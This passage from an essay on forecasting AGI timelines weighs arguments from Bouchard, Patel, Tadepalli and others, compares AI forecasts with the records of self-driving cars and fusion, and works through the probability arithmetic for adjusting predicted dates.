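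Bouchard also argued that if language models fell short, a new approach was extremely unlikely to go from first idea to AGI within seven years. Byrnes, who also doubts that language models will become AGI, replied that they had gone from obscurity to passing almost any written exam in about that time. Bouchard answered that they still weren't AGI, and gave two examples of slower progress. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, took 41 years to produce a breakthrough in image recognition. The first work on artificial neurons came 73 years before a machine beat a leading Go professional.

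Bouchard then wrote "Who knows" which comparison was the most apt. That is reasonable but hard to reconcile with "extremely unlikely". Someone who gave the three comparisons equal weight would put the chance of seven years at one in three, or somewhat lower because language models had not reached AGI in that time.

### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

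Some of his evidence comes from inside the AI companies, including METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. He also notes that the top tenth of agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. That shows how much they value the agents, but not how much faster the research is going.

Patel's other main argument is an analogy from mathematics to AI research. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability,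 and that AI companies need theory less than mathematicians do because they mainly want training methods that work.

This analogy is closer than the one with driving, since it compares similar models on two kinds of intellectual work. But a computer can check a formal proof using little compute, while a full test of a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Patel still accepts part of the sceptical case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is totally wrong to assume that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities that people have.

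Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project announced earlier dates for AGI within about a week of one another. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the project's update and Christiano's new predictions as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic, which Patel also cites. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with his essay. Counting these as three independent reasons to expect AGI soon would be the same mistake as multiplying overlapping features.

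### When evidence about AI should replace the comparison

Forecasters rely less on comparisons with other technologies once they can observe the one they want to predict, as Christiano could with robotaxis by 2023. They most need direct evidence about AI's contribution to its own development, which has no close parallel in cars or reactors.

But a measurement should replace the comparison only for the step it covers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is evidence about automating AI research, not about what comes afterwards. Even a superhuman AI researcher might need data from other fields before producing AI that beats the experts there, and collecting that data could take a long time. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were changing their forecasts too quickly.

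Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of superhuman AI researchers by 2028 and, if they arrive, a 40% chance of AGI within the following two years. The chance of both is 12%. If evidence from the AI companies raises the first figure to 70%, the chance of both rises to 28%. The delays to self-driving cars can still inform the 40% estimate, because the second step may include work where data is slow to collect and mistakes have serious consequences.

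AI's own forecasting record is also direct evidence, and it differs from the record for self-driving cars. Todd describes a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved such a problem less than two years later. But most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The delays to self-driving cars therefore deserve more weight in a forecast of economic change than in a forecast of what AI can do.

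Direct evidence can also mislead, as Karpathy's perfect ride in about 2014 did. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario has AI completing tasks more than 110 times as long as those it reliably completes at OpenAI and Google. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come. They add that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking its methods. Until it has them, the record of other technologies is still a useful warning about how wrong confident builders can be.

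### Stretching the date or widening the range

The simplest correction is to divide the actual wait in a past case by the predicted one and apply the result to a new forecast. If a company promises AGI in four years, different records imply very different waits:

| Record | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait | Four years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's predictions, checked in July 2026 | 1.3 | 5.3 years |
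| Christiano's ten cities | 1.4 | 5.6 years |
| AI company leaders' six-month promises | 1 to 3 | 4 to 12 years |
| The US fusion target of 1980, if a plant runs in 2038 | 2.9 | 12 years |
| Musk's 2015 promise of full autonomy | More than 5 | More than 20 years |

Lifland and Kokotajlo applied this kind of correction to their own scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

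Moving an AGI forecast to a later date makes sense if AGI resembles self-driving, where the remaining wait shrank as the cars improved. It makes less sense if AGI resembles fusion, where the target date has kept moving back and the 2038 in the table is only another forecast. Someone who thinks AGI may resemble fusion should instead reserve some probability for a wait that nobody can yet estimate.

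Suppose a forecaster has already lengthened a company's AGI timeline and now gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, 67% by 2034 and 90% by 2042. The forecaster then decides there is a 25% chance that AGI needs an undiscovered ingredient, in which case it won't arrive before 2050. The median becomes only two years later, 2034, but the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by 2042 rises from 10% to about 33%.

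That 25% should depend on what AI still cannot do and whether it is improving. If newer models still scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did, a missing ingredient would seem more likely. Another possible check is Ege Erdil's prediction, reported by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI still couldn't do either by the end of that year, even Erdil, who expects a long wait for full automation, would have underestimated how hard it is for AI to master unfamiliar tasks.
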